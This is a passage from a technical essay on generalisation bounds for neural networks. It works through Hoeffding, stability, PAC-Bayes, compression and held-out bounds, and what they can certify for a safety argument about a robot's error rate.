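Simeone and Romano call training loss an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. That is true of a model fixed before the data is drawn. It is also true at every step of single-pass training, provided that the program computes the loss before the update, because each batch is held-out data until the update uses it.

The estimate also has a margin of error in both directions. Hoeffding's proof still works when the network changes between examples, because each factor in its product has a conditional expectation of at most exp(s²/8), whatever came before. If the loss is between 0 and 1 and a stretch of training uses m examples, the average of the expected losses R(f_t) is at least the average recorded loss minus √(ln(1/α) / 2m), with probability at least 1 − α. It is at most the average recorded loss plus the same term, again with probability at least 1 − α. Neither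 bound contains τ or a complexity term.

A language model predicts the next piece of text from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. Mixing 1% of uniform guessing into its predictions limits the cross-entropy to about 15.4, and a million independent sequences then give a slack of about 0.019. However, the lower bound applies to the average expected loss over the stretch of training, and the final network's expected loss is usually a little lower. If the expected loss fell steadily by 0.02 during the stretch, its final value is 0.01 below the average.

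A very small model makes the differences between these quantities exact. Let the model be a single number that predicts a random quantity with variance 1, under squared loss. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example or small batch, can be set up so that this number is always the mean of the examples seen so far. After 100 examples:

| Quantity | Average value |
|---|---|
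| Training loss, recomputed for the finished model | 0.990 |
| Smallest possible expected loss | 1.000 |
| Expected loss of the finished model | 1.010 |
| Loss recorded before each update, averaged over the pass | 1.052 |

The recomputed training loss is below the expected loss, as it should be on average for an exact minimiser. The recorded loss is above it, because early predictions were based on only a few examples. Both come from the same run, and an engineer might call either one the training loss.

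In a second pass over the data, the network has already trained on these examples, so the recorded loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of R(f_t) and tends to be too low.

### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

A network that memorises its training data has R_n = 0, so the lower bound adds nothing to the fact that a loss cannot be negative. Collecting more data doesn't help if the network memorises that too.

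The bound is informative only if the training loss stays well above zero. The loss may stay high because the labels are noisy or the architecture is too small to represent the right answers. In both cases f* also has a high loss, so τ can be close to zero and the lower bound is genuine. The loss may also stay high because the optimiser stopped too early or got stuck, and then τ is large. The training loss alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

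This is harder to judge for large networks. If a network could have memorised the sample, a training loss of 0.30 is far above the smallest it could reach, but may still be close to the training loss of f*. Suppose the labels are so noisy that no model can have an expected loss below 0.30. A large network that stops at 0.30 then has τ near zero, and the lower bound holds. If the labels are clean and f* has a loss of 0.02, the same stopping point gives τ = 0.28. To tell these cases apart, the engineer has to know the noise level, for instance by having several people label the same examples, but the noise level alone would already give a lower bound on the expected loss.

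### Algorithmic stability

A different kind of theorem, based on how much the trained model depends on any one example, covers training procedures that do not minimise the training loss. A training procedure is γ-uniformly stable if replacing one training example changes the loss on every possible input by at most γ. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced a version in which an example is removed instead of replaced.

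Hardt and colleagues prove that stability limits the average gap in both directions:

|E[R] − E[R_n]| ≤ γ

To see why, suppose we train one network on a sample and a second on the same sample with one example replaced by a fresh one. The second network's loss on the fresh example is a training loss, so its average over samples is E[R_n]. The first network never saw that example, so its loss there averages E[R]. Because the two samples differ in only one example, the two networks' losses on the fresh example differ by at most γ.

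Therefore, expected loss is on average at least training loss minus γ, a bound that does not involve τ. An untrained network has γ = 0. A lookup table that stores the wrong command for every training scan has γ = 1, so the inequality correctly gives no useful lower bound on its expected loss.

For a single sample, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove an upper bound using McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any quantity that no single example can change much. Reversing the signs in their proof gives the lower one. For a loss between 0 and 1, and stated for replacement, it is

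R ≥ R_n − γ − (2nγ + 1) · √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − α. The factor 2nγ is costly. As Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, point out, the bound is not meaningful once γ reaches 1/√n. They reduced the slack to the order of √((γ + 1/n) · ln(1/α)). Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, improved on this and on a later result by Feldman and Vondrak, leaving an extra factor of ln n.

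Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed that factor. Their theorem limits the p-th moment of the gap, the p-th root of the average of |R − R_n|^p, to 33pγ + √(2p/n) for any p of at least 2. Setting p = ln(1/α) and applying Markov's inequality turns this into

|R − R_n| ≤ 2.718 · (33γ · ln(1/α) + √(2 ln(1/α) / n))

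with probability at least 1 − α, for α up to about 0.135. With a million examples and 95% confidence, the slacks compare as follows:

| Stability constant γ | Bousquet and Elisseeff | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n = 0.000001 | 0.0037 | 0.0069 |
| 1/√n = 0.001 | 2.45 | 0.28 |

The newer bound is worse for very stable procedures because of its large constants, but it still gives some information at γ = 1/√n, where the older bound is vacuous.

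Little further improvement is possible without extra assumptions. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proves that the gap can be of order γ + 1/√n. (The "lower bound" in its title is on the gap, not on expected loss.) *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) notes that the 1/√n term remains however small γ becomes, because even a fixed model's training loss varies from sample to sample.

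Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructs a stable procedure with a bounded loss whose gap matches the new bound up to constant factors, at every confidence level in the usual range. In his example, the expected loss exceeds the training loss. All the labels are zero, so the loss equals the prediction, and subtracting every prediction from the maximum loss makes the expected loss fall below the training loss by the same amount. Uniform stability alone therefore cannot give a much better lower bound on expected loss either. His learner is artificial, with exponentially many input features, and he notes that guarantees for a particular optimiser could be sharper if they used more information about it.

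Applying this to a network requires finding γ. Hardt and colleagues do so for stochastic gradient descent by imagining two runs on samples that differ in one example. The runs are identical until they reach that example, which usually takes many steps. After that, the difference between their weights can grow at each step, but small step sizes limit the growth.

For convex losses, γ is at most (2L²/n) times the sum of the step sizes, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights and the steps must not be too large. For non-convex losses between 0 and 1, they require the step size at step t to be at most c/t, and obtain

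γ ≤ (1 + 1/(βc)) / (n − 1) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1))

after T steps on one example each, where β limits how fast the gradient changes. Suppose n is one million and 2cL² = 1. If βc = 1, γ is at most 0.002 after one pass and 0.0063 after ten. If βc = 9, the limit is already 0.28 after one pass and becomes vacuous before ten.

The condition on step sizes is also far from common practice. A constant step size a satisfies it only with c = aT, which makes βc very large in a long run. The limit is then close to T/n, or about 1 after a single pass. Weight decay reduces the effective β, and dropout and gradient clipping reduce L, which helps but doesn't remove the problem. Hardt and colleagues also average over the random order of the examples, so their γ applies directly to the inequality for averages but not to the high-probability bounds above, which are for deterministic procedures.

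Stability cannot justify the lower bound for networks that memorise. If a procedure always reaches R_n = 0, the inequality |E[R] − E[R_n]| ≤ γ becomes E[R] ≤ γ, so the stability constant γ is at least as large as the average expected loss. A memorising network that errs on 15% of new scans has γ of at least 0.15. Bousquet and Elisseeff draw a similar conclusion about minimisers in general, arguing that a stable procedure has to accept a significant number of training errors, though ideally no more than the noise in the labels.

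They also show that uniform stability is useless for the 0-1 loss, where γ can only be 0 or 1. They instead use a graded loss that is never below the 0-1 loss, which suits an upper bound. A lower bound needs a graded loss that is never above it. For a two-class network, this could be 0 for every correct answer and rise from 0 to 1 as the score for a wrong answer grows to some margin. The expected error is then at least the expected graded loss. The drawback is that wrong answers in training with scores below the margin count for less than a full error.

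Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, offer another two-sided bound that doesn't require a minimiser. They divide the space of examples into K cells, fixed before training, and suppose that the loss on any example differs by at most v from the loss on a training example in the same cell. Then, for a loss between 0 and 1,

|R − R_n| ≤ v + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/α)) / n)

with probability at least 1 − α. A controller with two readings, ten ranges for each and seven commands has 700 cells, so a million examples give a slack of v + 0.03. Dividing each of the robot's 541 readings into just two ranges gives more than 2^541 cells, and the bound is vacuous.

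### Dependent examples

All the high-probability bounds above need independent examples, or fresh ones at each step. Successive robot frames don't meet this condition. Suppose the losses on neighbouring frames have a correlation of 0.9, and that the correlation decays geometrically as the frames get farther apart. The variance of the average loss is then about (1 + 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 19 times what it would be for independent frames, so 2,705 frames estimate the expected loss about as precisely as 142 independent ones. With 142 independent examples, Hoeffding's slack is 0.10, compared with 0.024 for 2,705.

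Dependence between the scans can be worse if they all come from one building but the robot will work in many. The number of independent examples is then closer to one than to 2,705. If that building is unusually cluttered, the training loss could be far above the expected loss across buildings, and recording there for longer would not correct this.

Near-copies in the log also weaken the stability bound. If each scan has nine, replacing one independent observation means replacing ten examples, which can change the loss by up to 10γ. Xu and Mannor give a robot's trajectory as an example of non-iid data, and they extend their approach to Markov chains, in which each observation depends on the one before.

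Duplicated text does less harm if the duplicates reflect how often the text occurs in use. A popular quotation that makes up 1% of the distribution will recur in an iid sample, and the model's low loss on it should count. Accidental copies can distort the recorded loss. Suppose a tenth of the sequences in a single pass repeat earlier ones that would be rare in use, and the model has a cross-entropy of 0.5 on these copies and 2.5 on new text. The recorded loss is 2.3, although the expected loss is about 2.5. The recorded loss is still a valid lower bound, but a looser one. If the corpus repeats text on which the model has unusually high loss, the recorded loss can exceed the expected loss, which makes the lower bound false.

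Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution. Suppose a robot errs on 40% of scans in hallways and 2% elsewhere. It spent half its time in hallways while collecting data, so its recorded error was 21%. Training then teaches it to avoid hallways, which now make up only 5% of its scans. If its accuracy in each place has not changed, its error in use is now 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%. The old training loss is more than five times the new expected loss, and no slack based on n accounts for the difference. Fresh scans collected by the current robot would give an unbiased estimate of its error, but only until the next update changes where it goes.

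### The conditions in practice

| Condition | Typical status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent examples | Doubtful for sensor logs and text with copies | Slack reflects a smaller n |
| Fixed distribution | Fails when the model's actions shape its data | Old training loss need not bound loss in use |
| Bounded loss | True of 0-1 loss; cross-entropy needs a minimum probability | Slack grows with the maximum loss |
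| Same loss in training and evaluation | Often fails, through cross-entropy, dropout, augmentation, smoothing or attacks | Floor applies only to the loss that training minimised |
| Penalty fixed in advance | True of preset penalties; tuning requires a count of possible settings | Slack grows slowly with the count |
| Small τ | Unknown for neural networks | Floor drops by τ |
| Training loss well above zero | Fails for networks that memorise | Floor is no better than zero |
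| Each batch fresh, loss taken before the update | True of a single pass without copies | Recorded loss estimates the average expected loss, without τ |
| Uniform stability with small γ | Proved for convex losses and for quickly shrinking steps | Two-sided bound without τ |

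## Whether upper bounds are informative for neural networks

An upper bound on expected loss can be valid for a network but vacuous, like the union bound for the robot's scan network, which has a slack of about 38. To support a claim that a network errs rarely enough, a bound must have a slack well below 1 and apply to the network that will be used. Most bounds for large networks fail at least one of these requirements.

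### Networks that fit random labels

Bounds that count models or labellings have a small slack only when the class of models is small. A network with millions of weights belongs to an enormous class, but training might reach only a simple part of it, in which case the count would greatly overstate the slack. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard image classifiers on random labels, with the images, architecture and training settings unchanged. Random labels contain nothing to learn, so a network should fail to fit them if training reaches only a simple part of the class.

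| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The small Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters, perfectly fitted random labels on 50,000 training images. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. Inception v3 fitted most of 1.28 million random labels from 1,000 classes.

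Suppose that R ≤ R_n + B holds for every data distribution, where B depends only on the number of examples and the class of models. With random labels, the small Inception network has R_n = 0 and R of about 0.90, so B must be at least about 0.90. The same B applies to the true labels, where the network's error is about 0.14. For the true labels, the bound therefore guarantees at best an error of about 0.90, which random guessing among ten classes also achieves. A better proof cannot reduce B below this value, because the random-label network has that gap.

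VC bounds have this form. Rademacher bounds also use the training inputs, but they ignore the true labels, so the argument applies to them too. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about uniform stability. The stability constant γ must hold for every possible training set, including one with random labels, so for this network γ is at least about 0.90 whatever the labels are.

Regularisation doesn't remove the problem. Inception v3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay. Without explicit regularisation, it reached 59.80% test accuracy on the true labels, where guessing would give 0.1%. Even small networks can memorise. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d. For the robot's 2,705 scans of 541 readings, 5,951 weights are enough, and the scan network has 361,127.

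*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks do not have a simple model class, even in an effective sense, yet generalise well on natural data. But the experiment shows which models training reaches when the labels are random, not whether training on natural labels reaches only simple ones. A bound could still be informative if its slack depended on the trained network and was large only for networks that had memorised noise.

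### Restricting the class to trained networks

Many researchers tried slacks of this kind, based for example on how far training moves the weights from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how such bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), so ten times as much data reduced it to about 37% of its previous value. Two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68, so the same increase in data multiplied them by at least 4.7. The weights moved farther with more data, which raised the bounds by more than the extra examples lowered them. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

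They then asked whether the fault lay in these particular bounds or in uniform convergence, the technique behind them. Write R_S(f) for the average loss of model f on a sample S. A uniform-convergence bound is a number U such that, with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of S,

|R(f) − R_S(f)| ≤ U for every f in the class

A smaller class allows a smaller U, so Nagarajan and Kolter make the class as small as they can. They discard a set of unusual samples with total probability at most α, and keep only the models that training produces from the remaining samples. If they removed any of these models, the bound would no longer cover every model that training might return from those samples.

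The paper's main example is a linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has a short part that reveals its class and a long part that is pure noise. The short part is 2y·u, where y is the label, u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and n is the number of training examples. The long part has D coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D. The weights start at zero, and training adds each input multiplied by its label. The weights on the short part become 2n·u, and the weights on the long part become the sum of the noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label.

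Take n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The classifier is right about an input when its score, multiplied by the correct label, is positive. That product has two parts:

| Input | From the short part | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| A training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| A training example with its noise reversed in sign | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

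The classifier makes no training errors and misclassifies only about 4 in 100,000 new examples. But it gets every reversed training example wrong, because it has memorised the noise in the originals.

Let S′ be the whole training set with its noise reversed. The noise is symmetric around zero, so S′ is as probable as S. Discarding samples with total probability α removes S or S′ in at most 2α of all draws, so if α is at most 1/4, both remain in at least half of all draws. The model trained on S is then in the class and S′ is among the permitted samples, but the model's loss on S′ is 1 while its expected loss is nearly 0. U must therefore be almost 1, which makes the bound practically vacuous even if the class contains only models with a tiny expected loss.

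Restricting the bound to trained models doesn't help because each model has its own bad sample. Uniform convergence lets us discard only one set of samples for all the models together, and that set is too small to contain every model's bad sample.

In a second example, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer neural network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which of two spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 1,000-dimensional space and have the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network's test error fell as the training set grew from 4,096 to 65,536 points. They then moved each training point to the nearest position on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of these points, although as a set they were as probable as the original sample. This misclassification is an experimental result, unlike the one in the linear example, which was proved.

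Only the lower bound on expected loss, R ≥ R_S − U, requires a large U, because the model's loss is 1 on the reversed sample while its expected loss is nearly 0. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result does not cover a purely one-sided bound, but they reply that existing techniques bound both sides. They also prove that PAC-Bayes bounds, which are usually stated for one side, are nearly vacuous in their examples. In the linear example, a one-sided upper bound over the same small class would hold with a tiny slack, but only because every model in the class already has a tiny expected loss, which is what the bound was supposed to establish.

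For lower bounds, the example confirms that a bound over a whole class can be useless even when every model in the class is good. The earlier lower bound for approximate minimisers avoids this problem because its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality only to f*.

The result is consistent with the theorem in learning theory that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in classification. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, that theorem concerns success on every distribution, so it doesn't imply that uniform convergence can explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution. A more practical limit on the result is that the examples use no explicit regularisation. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) acknowledges that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay, as many deployed networks are.

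Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks resemble the linear classifier in their example, with a simple boundary overall and many tiny distortions around the training points. Setting the linear classifier's noise weights to zero leaves few parameters, so ordinary bounds become informative. But those bounds apply to the modified classifier, and in this example no uniform-convergence argument can extend them to the original.

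### Bounds that ignore the data or the algorithm

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) considers bounds of any kind, including those that do not use uniform convergence. It calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the expected loss for every training algorithm and every data distribution. It proves that when the model class is rich compared with the sample, no bound that uses only the training set, the trained model and the class is uniformly tight.

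The proof uses the fact that the same evidence can arise in two very different situations. Suppose there are 2,000 equally likely inputs and a function class that can label them in every possible way. A training set of 1,000 examples leaves out at least half of the inputs. In one situation, the true labels follow a function h, and the algorithm happens to return h whenever h fits the sample, so its expected error is 0. In the other, the labels of the missing inputs are coin flips, and the algorithm returns some function that fits the sample. It is wrong on about half of the missing inputs, so its expected error is about 0.25 or more.

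An observer who sees only the sample and the returned function cannot tell the two situations apart, so any estimate computed from them is wrong by at least about 0.125 in at least one situation. The theorem gives the same figure, 1/8, for a sample half the size of the VC dimension. This failure affects at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution that Gastpar and colleagues consider.

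A bound can also use knowledge of the training algorithm, as stability bounds do. This helps with an algorithm that returns the same model whatever its data, since its training loss is then a good estimate of its expected loss. Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how well its error can be estimated. An algorithm that does well on some distributions must favour certain functions, and the sample may not reveal whether the true function is one of them. In their example with eleven labels, the expected error is either 0 or about 0.91, and no method can estimate it to within 0.45 with a probability above 0.6, compared with 0.5 for choosing between the two values at random.

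Gastpar and colleagues list several objections to applying the theorem to real networks. Their definition of a rich class might not fit the cases that matter, and some published bounds may depend on the distribution or algorithm in ways the theorem does not cover. Requiring a bound to be uniformly tight might also be unreasonable, since anyone can check whether it is tight for one particular network. This last objection matters most for a safety argument, which concerns one system and one source of data. An engineer who works with traffic signs could use a bound that is tight for traffic signs even if it is loose for random labels. The theorem implies that such a bound has to favour some kinds of data over others, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that authors state which kinds their bounds favour.

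### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which go back to work by McAllester in the late 1990s, express this preference as a probability distribution. Before seeing the training data, the designer chooses a distribution π over models, called the prior. Training then produces another distribution ρ, called the posterior, which can depend on the data in any way. The bound applies to a randomised network that draws new weights from ρ for each prediction. Let R(ρ) and R_n(ρ) be its expected loss and training loss, averaged over the draw of the weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − α, every ρ satisfies

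R(ρ) ≤ R_n(ρ) + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/α)) / 2n)

The complexity term KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(ρ(f)/π(f)) over models f drawn from ρ. It is zero if training leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as training concentrates on models that the prior considered unlikely. The proof has four steps:

1. For one fixed model f, the expectation of exp(2n(R(f) − R_n(f))²) over samples is at most 2√n. This is a relative of Hoeffding's inequality.
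2. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds for the average over models drawn from π. By Markov's inequality, that average is at most 2√n/α with probability at least 1 − α.
3. For any function g of the model, the average of g under ρ is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(g) under π. Taking g = 2n(R(f) − R_n(f))² shows that the average squared gap under ρ is at most (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/α)) / 2n.
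4. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so taking the square root gives the bound.

The bound limits the squared gap between R(ρ) and R_n(ρ), so R(ρ) is also at least R_n(ρ) minus the same slack. Because the bound holds for all posteriors at once, a designer can search for the one that gives the best result.

The number of weights does not appear in the bound. Suppose π and ρ are normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ for every weight, π centred on the random starting weights w_0 and ρ on the trained weights w. Then

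KL(ρ‖π) = ‖w − w_0‖² / 2σ²

and weights that training doesn't move add nothing. More noise makes the complexity term smaller, but it usually makes the network less accurate, which raises R_n(ρ).

This trade-off is severe in practice. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a slack of 0.1 requires a KL divergence of at most about 991. For a network with a million weights, the random noise vector is then typically more than 22 times as long as the distance training moved the weights, and the network has to stay accurate despite that noise. Giving each weight its own noise level makes this easier, because some weights tolerate far more noise than others.

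In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples by optimising the posterior ρ. Than and Phan (2025) point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* that such results bound the average error of a randomised network. They do not cover the single network an engineer would normally deploy. If ρ puts all its weight on that network, its KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite.

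A designer could deploy the randomised network itself, but it might then give different answers to the same input. The designer could instead use a majority vote of the models in ρ. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the models drawn from ρ are wrong, so the vote's expected error is at most 2R(ρ). A bound of 0.15 on the randomised network would give 0.30 for the vote. The network at the centre of ρ has no similar guarantee, although in practice it often does better than its noisy versions.

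### Compression bounds

A model that someone can describe in few bits belongs to a small class, whatever its original size. Suppose the designer fixes a code before seeing the training data, such that no complete description is the beginning of another. Giving a model with a description of b bits a share 2^(−b) of the failure probability turns the refined union bound into

R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + √((b · ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / 2n)

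with probability at least 1 − α, for every model the code can describe. This is close to a PAC-Bayes bound with a prior that favours short descriptions.

Unlike VC bounds, this bound can distinguish a network that has memorised random labels from one that has found a pattern. Random labels from ten classes for 50,000 images contain about 166,000 bits of information. For almost every such set of labels, any model that fits them perfectly therefore needs a description at least that long, which makes the slack at least 1.07 and the bound vacuous. Natural labels may allow a much shorter description, so the bound can be informative for a network that has found a pattern in them.

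Large networks need extreme compression. A ResNet50 has 25.6 million parameters and takes up about 102 megabytes at 32 bits each. To give a slack of 0.3 with the 1,281,167 training images of ImageNet, its description must fit into about 42 kilobytes, which is about 2,460 times smaller. Compression may also raise the training loss, which is part of the bound, so a tiny network that misclassifies half of its training images gets a poor bound however short its description is.

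*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou et al., 2019) combines a bound of this kind with existing compression algorithms and reports the first non-vacuous guarantees for realistic architectures on ImageNet. It also reports that networks that overfit more take more bits to describe, as the random-label calculation would suggest. The guarantee applies only to the compressed network. The original may well be more accurate, but the bound doesn't establish this, because compression can change the network's answers and nobody has bounded by how much.

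Language models have far more parameters but are also trained on far more data. Than and Phan report that in 2024 Lotfi and colleagues derived non-vacuous bounds for models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 by combining quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, with compression and fine-tuning. These bounds, too, apply to the modified models, and Than and Phan note that the compression sometimes produced low-quality models.

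How much compression a language model needs depends on what counts as one example. The language model in the single-pass example chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and has a cross-entropy of at most about 15.4, while guessing uniformly would give 10.8. With ten million independent documents, a slack of 2 allows a description of only about 61 kilobytes. If the documents contain ten billion tokens and each token counts as an example, the description can be about 61 megabytes. A model with 100 million parameters could then use nearly five bits per parameter, which quantisation alone might achieve.

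Tokens in a document are not independent, but Hoeffding's proof can be adapted, as for single-pass training, by comparing each recorded loss with the expected loss on that token given the text that actually came before it. This bounds the average of these expectations over the training text. A model could score well on that average and still do worse on new documents, whose opening passages it has never seen. A bound on R must therefore still use the number of documents, not tokens, as the sample size.

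### A bound claimed for unmodified networks

Than and Phan claim a non-vacuous bound that needs no compression, noise or retraining. They divide the input space into 200 cells, count the training images in each, and compute the bound's slack from these counts. For 30 networks trained on ImageNet, they report upper bounds on the expected error of about 30% to 56%, with at least 95% confidence. The networks' validation errors range from about 12% to 30%.

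The theorem behind these figures cannot be correct as stated. It requires only iid data, a bounded loss and a partition chosen independently of the training set and the trained model. When the cells come from randomly placed centres in the input space, the slack added to the training error depends only on how many images fall in each cell, so it is 36.65 percentage points for every network in the table. ImageNet with random labels has the same images and meets the same conditions. Inception v3 had a training error of 4.8% on it, so the theorem would limit its expected error to about 41.5%, but its actual error was 99.9%.

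The proof goes wrong when it compares the training loss within a cell with the expected loss there. It fixes the trained network and then treats the training examples in the cell as independent draws, so that the mean of their average loss is the network's expected loss in that cell. This step would be valid if the network had been chosen without those examples. But a network that has memorised its training examples has zero training loss in every cell, however badly it does on new inputs from the same cells. Xu and Mannor's earlier bound, which also divides the inputs into cells, avoids the error by including a term v for how much the loss can vary within a cell. For a network that has memorised noise, v is close to 1.

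All 30 reported bounds lie above the networks' validation errors, but adding 37 points to the training error of any reasonably good ImageNet classifier would also give a number above its validation error. Than and Phan also present a quantity called Align that has a correlation of 0.986 with test error across six networks. They compute Align on the validation set as a weighted sum of the network's errors in each cell. The validation error is also a weighted sum of these errors, so the two should correlate highly, and the correlation does little to explain generalisation.

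### Held-out data and what a training-data bound adds

Hoeffding's upper bound for a model fixed in advance also works with held-out loss. It has no complexity term and applies to the deployed network unmodified. With the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the bound is 0.55 percentage points above the held-out loss at 95% confidence. The table compares the resulting bounds with those that Than and Phan report for the randomly placed centres.

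| Network | Training error | Than and Phan's figure | Validation error | Held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 18.5% | 55.1% | 30.1% | 30.6% |
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1% | 49.8% | 23.9% | 24.4% |
| RegNet Y 128GF (end-to-end) | 5.6% | 42.2% | 11.8% | 12.3% |
| ViT L 16 V1 | 3.5% | 40.1% | 20.3% | 20.9% |

Even if Than and Phan's theorem were correct, the held-out bounds would be far tighter. The held-out bounds also rank the networks better. Than and Phan's figure is lowest for the vision transformer (ViT) because it has the lowest training error, but the RegNet makes far fewer errors on new images. Than and Phan reduce their slack to 26.5 points by using the validation images to place the cells. A held-out bound that uses the same images with their labels has a slack of about half a point.

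The held-out bounds in the table assume that nobody used the validation images to choose these networks, which is doubtful for such a popular benchmark. Correcting for a choice among a million candidates fixed in advance would raise the slack to only 1.3 points. The candidates are much harder to count when researchers base new designs on earlier scores, but a fresh test set avoids the need for a correction.

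PAC-Bayes bounds can come close to the held-out bound if the designer splits the data. The designer trains a network on one part, centres the prior on that network, and uses the rest to adjust the network and compute the bound. If the adjustment changes nothing, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior is zero, and with 50,000 examples in the second part the slack is 0.95 percentage points, a little more than the held-out slack. When such a prior makes a PAC-Bayes bound tight, most of the evidence comes from examples that were not used to choose the prior, as in an ordinary test.

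A bound from training data would be most useful where data are too scarce to set any aside. Suppose an engineer has only 300 labelled examples. Holding out 100 gives a slack of 0.122 and leaves 200 for training. If the engineer trains on all 300 instead, a compression bound matches that slack only if the model can be described in at most 8.6 bits, which means choosing it from about 400 preset candidates. That might be enough for a simple rule with a few adjustable thresholds, but not for a neural network trained from scratch.

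Gastpar and colleagues see a different purpose for training-data bounds. A validation set measures how well a network does but gives little insight into why. They think a good bound is a theory that predicts when learning will succeed and can guide the design of new systems. For example, if short descriptions explain good generalisation, a designer has a reason to prefer compressible networks before testing any. Existing bounds have not settled whether such explanations are right. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026) cite both negative and encouraging results, and write that it remains unclear whether theories of why small classes avoid overfitting apply to practical networks.

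## From average loss to rare inputs and other distributions

Suppose an engineer has a tight bound showing that the robot's expected loss R is at most 0.01. The bound limits the average loss over the data distribution P, but a safety argument usually needs more. It may have to cover a rare input within P, such as a child crawling in front of the robot, or a different distribution, such as inputs from a building the robot has never entered.

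### Rare regions

Let S be a region of inputs with probability p under P, such as the scans that show a crawling child. The splitting identity makes R the sum of p · R_in and (1 − p) · R_out. If the loss cannot be negative, the second part is at least zero, so

R_in ≤ R / p

If the expected loss is at most R = 0.01 and a region of inputs has probability p = 0.0001, the average loss inside the region is at most R/p = 100. This limit is vacuous for a loss that cannot exceed 1. For example, if a robot meets a crawling child on 0.0001 of its inputs and fails every time, those failures add only 0.0001 to its expected loss.

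The matching lower bound uses the fact that R_out is at most 1:

R_in ≥ (R − (1 − p)) / p

This is above zero only if R is above 1 − p, which for a rare region means the model is wrong almost everywhere. Whenever R lies between p and 1 − p, the two bounds permit every value of R_in from 0 to 1. The loss outside a rare region has much tighter limits. If R is at least 0.01, then R_out is at least (0.01 − 0.0001) / 0.9999, or about 0.0099, whatever the value of R_in. Such a lower bound on expected loss therefore implies that some error remains on ordinary inputs, but it doesn't constrain the error on rare ones.

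The upper bound becomes useful once R is well below p. To show that R_in is at most 0.1 when p = 0.0001, the engineer must show that R is at most 0.00001. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 15 billion examples for a margin that small. Far fewer are enough if the model makes no errors on them. When the true failure rate is u, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − u)^n, which falls below 5% once n reaches about 3/u. About 300,000 scans without an error would therefore be enough.

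However, only about 30 of those scans would fall in the region, and the other 299,970 would add almost nothing. Testing 29 scans from the region alone, with no failures, would establish the same limit. Collecting scans of crawling children on purpose takes much less work, but the scans must resemble those the robot will encounter in use, and scans of a doll on a laboratory floor may not.

By the same arithmetic, the engineer needs about 3 million independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is below one in a million scans. A single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. At ten scans a second, 3 million scans take 83 hours to record. If the losses on neighbouring scans have a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier example, the robot needs about 19 times as long, or 66 days. Retraining the network produces a different model, so the engineer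 has to start the count again. A rate of one failure per million scans would still mean one failure every 28 hours of driving.

### Separate bounds for separate kinds of error

An average also combines errors of very different severity. A robot that stands still when it should follow is a nuisance, while one that drives forward into someone is dangerous. A designer can give each kind of error a weight and bound the weighted sum, but ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds require the designer to choose the weights in advance.

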